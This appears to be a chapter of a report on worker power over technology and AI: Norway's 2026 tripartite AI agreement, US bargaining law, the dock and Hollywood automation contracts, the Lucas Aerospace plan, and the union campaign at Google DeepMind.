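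On October 2, 2026, the Norwegian government signed an agreement on AI at work with eight confederations of unions and employers. It runs until the end of 2029 and creates a coordination group that includes researchers and public agencies, according to Xinhua's *Norway reaches agreement with labor, employer groups on workplace AI use* (2026). No other Nordic country has such an agreement, as Scheistrøen (2026) reports in *Tripartite “superpower” to help roll out AI in Norwegian working life*. But it builds on participation rights that workers already have, and its announced commitments are to cooperate on matters such as skills, productivity and responsible use. LO's deputy leader, Henriette Jevnaker, said it was too early to name concrete measures to protect the workers most exposed to AI. Jevnaker also said that the rules of Norwegian working life must apply to the tech giants too, as Håbrekke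 (2026) reports in *Spillereglene i norsk arbeidsliv må gjelde for tek-gigantene òg*. When a Norwegian employer buys a model from an American lab, those rules apply to the employer but not to the lab. A data steward can read whatever documentation the lab has supplied, but the lab has no obligations to the steward.

Swedish unions and employers have mostly dealt with AI through existing agreements. The unions argue that AI tools are more than technical upgrades because they change how companies organize and monitor work. The distinction matters legally because employers must negotiate over major changes but may not have to negotiate over routine upgrades.

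These long-standing rights do not guarantee that unions are involved in practice, however. In a June 2026 survey by Akademikerne, a Norwegian confederation of professional associations, one in four people with higher education said that union representatives were not involved when their workplace introduced AI. Some respondents may not have known what their representatives were doing, but the confederation said the result was not good enough. Hilde Nagell, an adviser at the think tank Agenda who has written a book about Norway's computing pioneers, told Hagen that the union movement had forgotten its inheritance.

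## Union contracts on automation at American docks and film studios

American unions have no statute or national agreement like those Norwegian unions can rely on when an employer brings in new technology, so they have to win any say over machines in their own contracts. Federal law also lets employers refuse to discuss many of the decisions that matter most. Even so, dockworkers and Hollywood's writers and actors have won some limits on automation that go further than the Norwegian agreements.

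### What an American employer must bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions in private companies, requires employers to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. The employer does not have to agree, but before making a change it must meet the union, supply the information the union needs and consider its proposals. If the talks fail, the union may strike.

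Either side may refuse to discuss other lawful subjects. They may agree to include such a subject in a binding contract, but neither may insist on it until the talks break down. A union at an AI lab could therefore ask for a vote on model releases, and the lab could lawfully grant one. But if releases are not a mandatory subject, the union could not lawfully strike for that vote. British law makes even fewer subjects mandatory.

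Two Supreme Court cases largely define the boundary. The first began in 1959 at a factory in Emeryville, California, owned by Fibreboard, a paper products company. The maintenance workers' contract was due to end on July 31, and their union had asked for talks in May. The company put off meeting until July 27, when it announced that it had definitely decided to contract out the work. It expected to save about $225,000 a year, largely through lower benefits, stricter work quotas and closer supervision. Four days later it dismissed the maintenance workers, and the contractor's employees took over.

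In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the company should have bargained with the union before replacing its maintenance workers with others who did the same work in the same plant. The company had invested no new capital and had not changed its business. It wanted to cut labor costs, which unions and employers regularly negotiate over. The Court upheld an order to reopen the maintenance department, reinstate the workers with back pay and bargain.

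Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wanted to keep the ruling narrow. In a separate opinion joined by two other justices, he wrote that choices such as product design and investing in "labor-saving machinery" lie "at the core of entrepreneurial control", so employers should not have to bargain over them. The opinion was not binding, but a majority of the Court adopted much of its reasoning 17 years later.

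### Decisions and their effects

The second case concerned a cleaning company with about 35 workers at a nursing home in Brooklyn. The company was losing money there, and the home would not raise its weekly fee from $250 to $500. In July 1977, soon after the workers voted for a union, the company told them they would lose their jobs in three days. The union asked for a delay to negotiate, and the company refused.

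In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for purely economic reasons. The majority reasoned that advertising, financing and product design affect employment only indirectly, while work rules and the order of layoffs are almost entirely about employment. Closing part of a business is harder to classify because it destroys jobs for reasons that may have nothing to do with the workers. An employer must bargain over such a decision only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business, and the Court found that it did not for purely economic closures.

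The company still had to bargain over the effects of closing, such as severance pay, and to do so "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time". Such bargaining mostly settles what workers receive when they lose their jobs, whereas bargaining over the decision itself can save those jobs. A union may still use talks over effects to suggest alternatives.

One of the Court's reasons was the majority's fear that compulsory talks would give unions "a powerful tool for achieving delay" when managers might need speed and secrecy. This matters for oversight because delay is one of the few things that worker representatives have reliably achieved elsewhere, as at Volkswagen in 2026 and in the French cases on AI tools.

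The justices expressly left automation to be judged on the facts of each case. According to the law review article *Subcontracting and the Duty to Bargain*, lower courts had meanwhile narrowed the 1964 ruling, and many employers have to bargain over contracting out only when the decision is based on labor costs. Another article, *Distinctions Without Differences*, suggested that the 1981 ruling might change employers' obligations less than it first appeared.

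Federal law protects most lab employees who form a union, but it would give that union a say over an odd mix of decisions. If a lab hired a cheaper contractor to do its safety testers' work in the same way, it would probably have to bargain first, as Fibreboard should have done. If it replaced the testers with an automated system, it would have to bargain over severance pay, but the Court left open whether it would have to bargain over the decision itself. If it released a model that had failed its tests, it would probably not have to bargain, because that is a choice about a product.

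Unions can get around part of this limit by bargaining over staffing and pay instead of machines. An employer may be free to buy a crane, but how many people work with it and what they are paid are terms of employment. The dock and studio contracts mostly use this approach.

### The Pacific docks in 1960

In the 1950s, longshore workers on the Pacific coast still moved most cargo by hand, and their union, the ILWU, enforced rules that made the work last. The rules limited the weight of each load, set a minimum crew size, and sometimes required dockworkers to take cargo off a truck's pallet and restack it unnecessarily. Harry Bridges, the union's president, came to believe that the union could delay machinery but not keep it out, and that it made more sense to sell the rules while they still had value.

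Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, dock employers gained the right to bring in machines, cut crews and drop unnecessary handling of cargo. In return, they promised not to lay off any fully registered worker because of the changes. They also agreed to pay about $5 million a year into a fund until mid-1966, for a total of $29 million including an earlier payment.

Part of the fund guaranteed fully registered workers the equivalent of 35 hours' pay a week if machines, rather than a slump in trade, left too little work. The rest went mainly to older workers who retired. Someone who retired at 65 after 25 years on the docks received $7,920 on top of a pension, and there were incentives to leave earlier.

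At first the bargain looked excellent for both sides. Trade grew, partly because of the Vietnam War, so the employers never had to pay the guaranteed wages. The unused money went to the workers, and the employers probably saved several times what they had paid in.

Containers carried little of the coast's cargo in 1960 but spread quickly from the late 1960s. A ship that had kept large dock crews busy for days could now leave after a day or so, and much of the packing moved to inland warehouses where the union was weak. The workforce shrank, mostly because employers did not replace people who retired. When the two sides renewed the agreement in 1966, they raised the retirement payment but dropped the wage guarantee, just before dockworkers began to need it. In 1971 the union went on strike for the first time in more than 20 years, and after a long dispute it won a new guarantee of weekly pay.

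The 1960 agreement is a good example of workers sharing in the gains from automation, but a less encouraging model for oversight. The union had something close to a veto over new methods and exchanged it for money, and neither side foresaw how far the technology would go. Staff at an AI lab could make a similar trade by accepting a large bonus in return for giving up a say over internal deployment.

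### The East and Gulf Coast contract of 2025

Dockworkers from Maine to Texas belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association, which has been less willing to accept automation in exchange for compensation. Its contract expired on September 30, 2024, and about 45,000 members walked out the next day in the union's first coastwide strike since 1977. President Biden declined to seek a court order sending them back to work.

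The strike lasted three days. The union suspended it after employers offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years, which would take the top basic rate from $39 an hour to $63. Talks on automation continued until the two sides reached a deal in January 2025, a week before a second deadline. Members overwhelmingly approved the contract in February, and it runs until September 2030.

The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may use partly automated machines, such as remotely supervised cranes that stack containers, but only with staffing protections. In the 2025 deal, employers gained more room to modernize and promised jobs to go with the new cranes.

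The Pacific union, by contrast, accepted contract terms in 2008 that let employers build automated terminals, and some now operate at Los Angeles and Long Beach. Ports on the two coasts use similar technology and handle similar cargo, so much of the difference between their contracts comes from what each union wanted.

A ban on driverless equipment gives a union a stronger right of consent over new machines than Norwegian data stewards or most German works councils have. But this part of the contract only requires that a person have a job beside the machine, so it would allow an unsafe crane with a full crew and forbid a perfectly safe one with no crew.

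### The writers' agreement of 2023

Film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, had been a minor concern when their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), signed its previous contract. By the end of the strike, the WGA had won a separate contract article on generative AI.

The WGA (2023) summarizes the main terms. A studio may not require a writer to use AI software, and it must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. AI cannot count as a writer, and AI-generated text cannot reduce a writer's credit.

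Suppose a studio has a chatbot produce a screenplay and hires someone to rewrite it. A rewrite normally pays less than an original script, and the original author shares the credit. Under the agreement, the studio must treat the person it hires as the screenplay's first writer, according to WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members. The studio may still use the chatbot, but it loses most of the money it might have saved on the writer.

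The agreement also gives studios a veto over writers' use of AI. A writer needs the company's consent, and the company can refuse, for example because AI might weaken its copyright in the script, as *Business Musings* (2023) points out. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026), from a think tank that favors stronger unions, is therefore only partly accurate when it describes the result as writers deciding whether and how to use AI.

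The largest gap concerned training AI models on the studios' large archives of scripts, which AI developers would like to use. The WGA and the studios agreed that the law was unsettled and that "each party is reserving all rights", as quoted in the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. The union could therefore still argue that training on its members' scripts was forbidden, and the studios could argue that it wasn't. Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI* reports that the union did not immediately answer when a reporter asked whether the clause banned training or only let the union object to it.

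Studios agreed to meet the union at least twice a year, if it asked, to discuss how they were using AI and how they planned to use it. These meetings are confidential. They resemble the finance committees in German companies, since the union hears about plans but has no say over them.

### What the writers settled in 2026

The WGA's next round of talks took about three weeks and ended without a strike, which Fortune (2026) called a surprise. The main gain was money for the union's troubled health fund, not AI terms. According to the WGA, the deal should bring the fund at least $321 million more over the term, including $280 million in new money from the companies. In exchange, the union accepted a four-year contract instead of a three-year one, as WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains. The contract's AI terms are therefore fixed until May 2030, unless both sides agree to reopen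 them.

The writers kept everything from 2023 and added one right concerning AI training. The agreement (WGA 2026) requires a company to notify the union in writing if it licenses scripts to train an AI system. The union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any".

The clause requires notice only when a company licenses scripts, for payment, to an outside firm to train a commercial product that is open to the public and creates new material. A studio would not have to give notice if it trained its own model on its own scripts or licensed them to its parent company's AI division. The second exception could matter at Amazon MGM Studios, whose parent develops AI models. The clause also sets no deadline for notice, and it applies when a company "grants a license", so the notice may arrive after the deal is done.

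The writers therefore won a meeting and a right to information, but no power to refuse a license and no guaranteed share of the money. The 2023 agreement did not settle whether anyone needs writers' permission to train AI on their scripts, and that question is still open. The union is pursuing it in court instead. In October 2026 it joined two briefs supporting *The New York Times* in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

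### What the actors settled in 2026

Actors have more to lose to AI because a studio can copy their faces and voices. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck in 2023 and won a rule that studios need an actor's consent to make a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of that person. But SAG-AFTRA confirmed in a list of answers for members that a producer could refuse to hire someone who withheld consent. This weakened the right, especially for actors with small parts, who usually can't risk losing a job the way a star can.

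The 2026 talks between SAG-AFTRA and AMPTP, the alliance that bargains for the studios, began on February 9, paused after five weeks while the studios negotiated with the writers, and ended on May 2, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Media City Groove reports that just over 91 percent of voters approved the contract, though only about 19 percent of members voted. Some members disliked being tied to a four-year deal when AI was changing so quickly.

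The hardest issue was synthetics, AI-generated performers who look human but are not copies of any particular person. The best-known is Tilly Norwood. Observers expected the union to demand that studios using a synthetic pay what a human actor would have earned into a fund. The studios rejected this "Tilly Tax" because they had no real cases to base it on, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

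The studios and the actors' union agreed on a procedure for using synthetic performers. Studios say they do not intend to put one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both an actor and a digital replica of one. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain. If they disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages larger than an actor's pay for the role, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

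A producer might want a synthetic performer to play a pilot in a crash scene because the stunt is too dangerous. The union could answer that a replica of a real actor would be just as safe, and the actor would get paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects such a dispute to take about a month, a long time for a studio that has already booked the set.

The contract does not define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland sees this as a deterrent, since a studio cannot be sure how an arbitrator will rule. The union can't be sure either, and one ruling against it could make synthetics much easier to use. The procedure also leads to damages, which a studio might decide to pay. It is best understood as a strong consultation right backed by possible damages, the size of which nobody yet knows.

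Several smaller terms close gaps in the 2023 rules. Replicas that studios build from ordinary footage now have the same protections as those built from scans. For films that begin shooting in July 2027 or later, studios will need an actor's consent before using a replica to dub them into another language. Studios must have a business reason they can state before they ask to scan someone, but they don't have to volunteer it. The actors' clause on AI training, which is almost the same as the writers', provides notice of certain licenses and a meeting on request.

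The term most relevant to an AI lab bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. Video game actors won a similar protection in 2025 after a strike of nearly a year, according to the Roosevelt Institute. A strike works only if the employer cannot carry on without the strikers, and without this term a studio could have used replicas to finish a film while its cast picketed. An AI lab could likewise use the coding systems its engineers built to replace them during a strike, so their contract would need a similar clause more than almost any other.

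### Why these unions could win

Dockworkers can impose large costs very quickly. Ships keep arriving during a strike, and a factory waiting for parts may have to stop within days. A writers' strike takes longer to hurt studios, which had finished scripts to film when the 2023 strike began. By the time it ended, the strike had halted about $10 billion worth of productions, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The studios remembered what the last strikes had cost, and neither the writers nor the actors had to strike in 2026.

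Employers also had few substitutes. A port cannot move to another state, and most large ports on the same coast were on strike too. A studio can recast a small part but cannot replace the star whose name sold the film. AI is starting to offer substitutes for both writers and actors, so it made sense for their unions to set terms before studios came to depend on it. TheWrap notes that studios have always resisted writing rules for technology they don't yet use, though a union's position is strongest at roughly that stage.

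Coverage across the industry made the terms easier for employers to accept. The AMPTP bargains for all the major studios, and the East Coast port employers also bargain as a group, so no company has to fear that a rival will get a looser contract. This might be the hardest condition to reproduce in AI, because the labs have no employers' association that bargains with a union for all of them. A lab that agreed on its own to delay releases would worry about losing customers to labs with no such agreement, and its staff might worry too.

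Few other American workers have these advantages. The Roosevelt Institute points out that legal services, finance and office administration are among the sectors most exposed to AI and among the least unionized.

### Contracts that stop at the employer

Like the Norwegian rules, all these agreements bind the company that uses the technology, not its developer. The port employers must keep people beside their cranes, but the manufacturer can build a fully automatic model and sell it in other countries. A studio must tell a writer if a draft came from a chatbot, but the agreement places no obligations on the chatbot's developer.

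The clearest example of the problem is the notice clause on training. It requires a studio to tell the union when it licenses scripts to an AI developer, but it does not apply when the developer copies the same scripts from the internet without a license. The union then has to rely on copyright law, and its contract gives it no way to find out what the developer has taken.

Unions may also face the same problem with AI vendors as German works councils. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that dependence on proprietary systems can limit what employers and worker representatives are able to inspect. A studio might not know what went into the model it uses, and so be unable to tell the writers' union.

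Staff at a frontier lab would at least be bargaining with the company that develops the AI, though American law would let the company refuse to negotiate over many decisions about its models. A contract modeled on Hollywood's would probably protect researchers' pay, credit and jobs when the lab automated its own research, but contain few terms on what the resulting model could do to anyone else.

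### Insiders and productivity

Economists' standard objection to clauses like these is that a union bargains for people who already have the jobs. If its contract requires more workers than the job needs, shipping costs more, and importers and their customers pay for it without having had a say in the contract. People who would have found work in businesses that cheaper shipping made possible also lose out, probably without ever knowing it.

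Unions may also protect senior workers at the expense of newer ones. On the Pacific docks in 1960, the guaranteed pay covered only fully registered workers, although a second group, known as B men, did much of the same work. Newer workers can also lose out where no union contract covers machines. Marciniak cites a study of German manufacturing in which robots displaced jobs but total local employment did not fall correspondingly, partly because services grew and fewer young people entered manufacturing.

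Supporters of the unions reply that higher productivity does not automatically help everyone. The Roosevelt Institute cites research by economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that most of the gains from automation go to the owners of capital, while displaced workers often earn less for years. Bargaining is one way to share those gains, and it may also increase them. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* reports that workplaces with high trust and investment in skills tend to get better results from AI. This fits the European survey in which workplaces with representation used more robots, though neither finding proves that representation was the cause.

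The reply works best for the 1960 agreement, which let employers introduce machines and gave workers a share of the savings. It works fairly well for the writers, whose contract lets studios use AI but not to cut a writer's fee. It is weakest for the ban on fully automated terminals, because banned machines produce no gains to share. Even there, the loss is uncertain, because automated terminals can save on labor without moving containers any faster, and the contract allows partly automated ones.

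Delay could have a benefit at an AI lab that it lacks at a port. A late release costs the lab and its customers money, but if the model is dangerous, the delay may protect people who would never have bought it. That benefit would justify a union's power to delay releases only if the union used the power for safety. The dock and studio contracts give little reason to expect this, since the unions negotiated them to protect their members' work.

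Nurses come closer to having that motive. The Roosevelt Institute reports that in a 2024 survey of more than 2,300 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, over 60 percent did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The union responded by calling for hospitals to keep unproven AI away from patients. Such a rule would give nurses some job security, but they also see what happens to a patient when a system makes a mistake.

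## Lucas Aerospace workers' plan for different products

In the 1970s, union representatives at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft parts, tried to bargain over what the company made. American dock and film unions mostly left that decision to the employer and bargained over how their members would work with new machines. The Lucas representatives expected job cuts, and about half of the company's work was for the military. In January 1976 they published a plan for some 150 other products the company could make. The company never adopted it.

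### A committee across thirteen unions

Lucas Aerospace cut its workforce from 18,000 in 1970 to about 13,000 in 1974, according to *The Lucas Aerospace workers' campaign* (Elliott, 1977). Elliott advised the workers as a volunteer, so the account is sympathetic. The employees worked at 17 sites and belonged to 13 unions, and management preferred to deal with one site or one union at a time.

The shop stewards, elected by union members to represent them in each workplace, formed a joint committee known as the combine to coordinate their side. It brought factory workers together with engineers, designers and technicians. Each site sent one elected steward and had one vote. The combine could only recommend policies to the stewards at each site, and the company never formally recognized it as a negotiating body. It still won disputes over pensions and over health and safety.

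In November 1974 a delegation met Tony Benn, the Labour government's industry secretary, to discuss nationalizing the company. Benn warned that military orders might shrink and suggested considering other products. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017) quotes a diary entry in which Benn called the combine "a complete shadow administration". The stewards took his advice but wrote the plan themselves, without waiting for nationalization.

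### Where the ideas came from

The combine first wrote to 150 outside organizations and individuals, many in the environmental movement, and got useful ideas from only three. It then asked the stewards at each site what the workforce could make with the skills and machines it already had. Project teams formed at the sites, and Burnley, the largest, held a mass meeting. The combine also asked community groups and possible customers what people needed. After several months of drafting, the plan filled five documents of about 200 pages each.

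The stewards expected roughly half of the products to make a profit and considered the other half useful but unprofitable for the time being. They feared that managers would take the profitable ideas and drop the rest, so they gave the company only an outline built around twelve products. This was understandable, but the stewards were asking managers to accept a plan they had not fully seen.

One of the simpler products was the Hobcart, a small vehicle for children with spina bifida, a condition that can make walking difficult. A more ambitious proposal was a light vehicle with rubber wheels that could run on both roads and rails. It could climb steeper slopes than a train, so a country building a railway could use steeper, cheaper routes. The workers built and tested a prototype with North East London Polytechnic.

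Another proposal was a retarder, an electromagnetic brake on a vehicle's drive shaft that takes some strain off the ordinary brakes, which can fail when they overheat. In May 1975 a coach crash in Yorkshire killed 32 people. The stewards wrote that only about a tenth of Britain's 75,000 buses and coaches had retarders. Bob Cryer, a Labour MP, read this passage aloud in a debate recorded as *Lucas Aerospace* in Hansard, Parliament's official record. The workers had identified a danger to the public and a way to reduce it, though the danger was in other companies' vehicles.

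### Technical and commercial skill

*The Engineer*, a fairly conservative management journal, praised the stewards' technical and economic research, and the prototypes worked well enough to test. It is less clear that the products would have sold, and the combine had left marketing to the company. In a 1983 review that McLoughlin discusses, Grahame Thompson objected that a feasible design is not necessarily a viable product, and that the plan was too ambitious for a workforce spread over so many sites.

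The stewards did show some commercial judgment in an earlier dispute at Hemel Hempstead. In 1975 management wanted to cut 480 jobs there by ending production of industrial ball screws, which are precision parts used in machine tools. The stewards wrote a 40-page market study arguing that demand was booming and that the real problem was poor marketing. Workers also banned overtime and threatened to occupy the plant and keep it running. Management dropped the plan, and nobody lost their job. It is hard to tell whether the study or the threat mattered more. The workers were also defending an existing product, which is easier than launching a new one.

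### Management's reply

The company replied in April 1976 that it would concentrate on aerospace and defense, arguing that the best way to protect jobs was to keep making the products it already made well. It also rejected the idea that aircraft, including military ones, were not socially useful. Managers offered to discuss some of the workers' proposals site by site.

The combine saw this as a rejection and an attempt to divide it. The combine had deliberately chosen products that several sites would have to make together. Management also sent the reply to individual union officials rather than to the committee that wrote the plan. According to Cryer, it took the stewards three years to get management to discuss the plan with them, and that discussion took place in a television studio.

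Local managers were sometimes more receptive. In September 1976, managers at Burnley agreed to develop heat pumps, which work like refrigerators but supply heat. The following January they approved two gas-powered prototypes, which were later tested in public housing in Milton Keynes. Full production would have required other sites to cooperate, and the project did not lead the company to adopt the wider plan.

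### The unions and the government

The combine turned to the government for help. By then Benn had left the industry department, and the remaining ministers told the stewards to go through official union channels. That meant the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, which spoke for the engineering unions nationally. In April 1978 the Confederation declined to recognize the combine because its constitution had no provision for such committees.

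The national unions had some reason to be wary, because the combine joined members of 13 unions in a body that none of the unions' leaders controlled. The Trades Union Congress, Britain's main union federation, encouraged the stewards at first but apologized after one union complained that it had interfered. TASS, which represented many of the technicians, put some of the plan's ideas into its 1976 pay claim, but its general secretary later told officials that the plan was not union policy.

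Les Huckfield, a junior industry minister, told the Commons that different levels of the same union were giving the department opposite advice. That was a real difficulty, but ministers responded by telling the stewards to settle the matter with the company through the Confederation. This left the stewards stuck, because the company would not meet them and the Confederation would not recognize them.

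The government could press the company as a buyer of military aircraft and through the planning agreements it had promised to negotiate. Under these agreements, companies would discuss their long-term plans with ministers and unions in return for public support. But the agreements were voluntary, and an opposition member pointed out that only one private company had signed one in four years (Hansard, 1978).

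Ministers were also reluctant to disturb a successful arms industry. Huckfield put its exports at about £850 million a year and argued that they depended on the British forces buying the same equipment. He thought a large-scale switch to civilian products would take around five years, and worried that it would cost jobs among workers already making such products elsewhere. These were reasonable objections to a rapid conversion, but they don't explain why the government could not have insisted on a feasibility study of a few products.

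The government's best chance to back the plan came in 1978, when management planned to close sites in Liverpool, Bradford and Coventry. Managers told the industry department about the reorganization on March 14 and met the Confederation afterwards, according to a written answer in Hansard (1978). Without consulting the combine, the department then agreed to provide about £8 million in support, including new factories in Liverpool and Bradford, although total jobs would still fall. After 1979 a Conservative government rejected the plan outright.

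### Whether a legal right would have helped

British law gave the stewards no right to bargain over products, so the company could refuse to discuss their plan. In 1977 the Bullock report, commissioned by the government, proposed giving workers in large companies as many board seats as shareholders, but Parliament never passed such a law.

German works councils can make an employer discuss their proposals for protecting jobs. A similar right would have given the Lucas stewards the meeting they spent three years seeking. It would also have solved the problem of recognition, because neither the company nor a national union can deny a works council's legal standing. But managers could still have rejected the plan at the meeting, as they did in writing.

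The stewards also needed better information. Ernie Scarbrow, the combine's secretary, complained that management gave each site only small, disconnected pieces of it, so nobody could see the company's overall strategy. In 1978 the Confederation finally set up a working party that included some combine members. Audrey Wise, another Labour member, told the Commons that even then management at some sites ordered staff to withhold all information from the working party.

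The working party still found useful information. It estimated that modernizing a foundry in Coventry would cost £200,000, compared with the company's estimate of £500,000, and discovered that most of the company's casting designers did not know what the foundry could do. The lower estimate may have been too optimistic, since the working party's members wanted to save the site. But managers should at least have made sure that their designers knew what the foundry could do before planning to close it.

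### Later influence

According to Renew Extra Weekly's *The Lucas Plan 50 years on* (2026), Elliott still thinks the workers failed because the company would not give up its right to manage. In *Looking forwards to the Lucas Plan*, Smith (2026) agrees that they missed their immediate aims but argues that their ideas had a wider influence. Workers at companies such as Vickers and Chrysler drew up their own plans. In the 1980s the Greater London Council, then left-wing, supported workshops where local people could design and build prototypes.

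More recently, workers occupying a former car parts factory in Italy have started making cargo bikes and solar panels, according to INDEP's *Lucas Plan 50th Anniversary Celebration* (2026). These are successes for socially useful production, but they mostly bypassed the employer, so they are weak evidence that workers can change what a company makes when its managers object.

### Whether workers should shape what a company makes

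Employees know what their skills and machines can do, and they lose their jobs if managers choose badly. The public also had a stake in Lucas, since taxpayers paid for much of its military work. Wise argued that the company did not belong only to its owners, because its workers' labor had built its wealth.

Owners can reply that they would bear most of the losses if a new product failed. Customers may also want something different from what workers think they should have. And people disagree politically about what counts as "socially useful". Thompson thought the plan barely examined the term, and argued that weapons could be useful to a country that needed to defend itself. The combine itself accepted that no single group of workers could give a representative assessment of what society needs.

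The workers had a strong case for being heard, but a weaker one for choosing the products alone. Overseeing an AI lab would require less, since a committee of employees could point out that a model had failed its safety tests without deciding what society needs. But if the committee wanted to refuse a military customer, it would face Thompson's objection, because people who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about whether an army should have it.

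### When jobs and conscience conflict

The stewards put jobs first among their stated aims. The summary in the Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee's *Corporate Plan* (1976) gives the plan's subtitle as "a contingency strategy as a positive alternative to recession and redundancies". Some stewards also objected to weapons on principle. Phil Asquith, a steward and member of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, did not want to lobby for more military orders, though some colleagues had done so before. The combine described defense cuts as inevitable and desirable.

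Because the stewards expected those cuts anyway, they could oppose weapons and protect jobs with the same plan. We can't tell from their example how many workers would have supported it if military orders had been secure. Elliott reports that the combine planned to wait for redundancies before pushing hardest, since the workforce would be difficult to mobilize earlier. Some activists disagreed and thought many of their colleagues already supported the plan on principle.

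The pressure could ease quickly, as it did at the Marston Green factory in Birmingham. In October 1975 the factory lost a military contract, which threatened two thirds of its 400 jobs. Its stewards quickly drew up a small plan for other products, such as remote-controlled machines for dangerous work. Then the company found more aerospace work, and the immediate threat passed. The Confederation concentrated on employment throughout and campaigned for orders for a British airliner.

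British defense spending is now rising, so arms company workers have less reason to fear losing jobs that depend on it. Employees at a growing AI lab are in a similar position, since they could lose pay by refusing a model or a customer, or lose their jobs if the lab fell far enough behind. Colleagues who object on principle, such as the Google staff who oppose military contracts, cannot promise that a refusal will make anyone's job safer.

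The Lucas stewards' method could still reduce the conflict. They proposed other work for the same people, and suggested retraining instead of layoffs if the new products were not ready in time. Staff who opposed releasing a model that was good at breaking into computer systems could likewise propose a restricted version for the companies that defend those systems. This would preserve some of the lab's revenue and the engineers' work. If even the restricted version was too dangerous, the staff would still have to decide how much pay they were willing to give up.

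## The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Some employees at Google DeepMind's London headquarters are trying to form the first union at a frontier AI lab. They want Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries and to give them a say in how it develops and deploys its models. By early December 2026 they had not won recognition. Even if they win it, British law would require Google to negotiate over much less than they are asking for.

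### From Project Maven to the Pentagon agreement

Google employees have ended a military contract before, without a union. In 2018 thousands signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a US military program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Several resigned, and Google gave up the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The company also promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

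The protest changed what Google did but did not end Maven, and staff at any single company would face the same limit. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the US military has reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war.

In February 2025 Google removed the promise from its public website. The union drive began that month, according to a WIRED story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal. Critics said the deal set few enforceable limits and could lead to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A Google spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, said the company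 was proud to support national security and still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

A company that refuses such a deal can lose business. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have signed similar agreements, but Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google employees also told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry have left them with less leverage than they had in 2018.

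### The request and the refusal

Before the DeepMind campaign, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU) had campaigned for recognition across Google UK. Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* gives ordinary workplace reasons for that earlier campaign, including pay, grievance procedures and the mass layoffs of 2023. The DeepMind campaign grew out of ethical objections instead.

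In spring 2026 the CWU asked its members at DeepMind whether to seek recognition, and 98 percent of those who voted said yes. On May 5 the two unions made their request public. Their letter gave management 10 working days to recognize them or agree to mediated talks.

Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage, which was fair, since only existing CWU members could take part. The union's statement, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), gives the percentage but not the number of voters. The 98 percent is therefore strong evidence of the members' determination but reveals very little about what the rest of the office wants.

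On May 19 Google turned down the request but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. A spokesperson described the request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Those are the subjects that the law covers. The CWU's statement the next day described a campaign about weapons, surveillance and moral refusal, which were the reasons people had joined.

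The talks failed, and after a series of meetings staff felt that management did not take their demands seriously. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that managers had "refused to come to the table" and left the matter to human resources, which treated it as a formality. Tom Hewett, a spokesperson for the lab, said the lab had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to employees who wanted a union and to those who opposed one.

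The two accounts may be compatible. Companies normally send human resources staff to meetings about pay and hours, and those staff could have listened politely to every complaint. But they could not have changed a contract with the Pentagon, so employees who wanted to discuss such a contract would have found the meetings useless.

On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can order a British employer to recognize a union.

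### How a British union wins recognition

Recognition means an employer accepts a union as the negotiator for a defined group of workers, known as the bargaining unit. An employer may agree voluntarily. If it refuses, the union can try to compel recognition in six steps.

1. The union writes to the employer and asks for recognition. The employer has 10 working days to respond.
2. If the employer refuses but is willing to talk, the two sides have another 20 working days, which they can extend by agreement, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).
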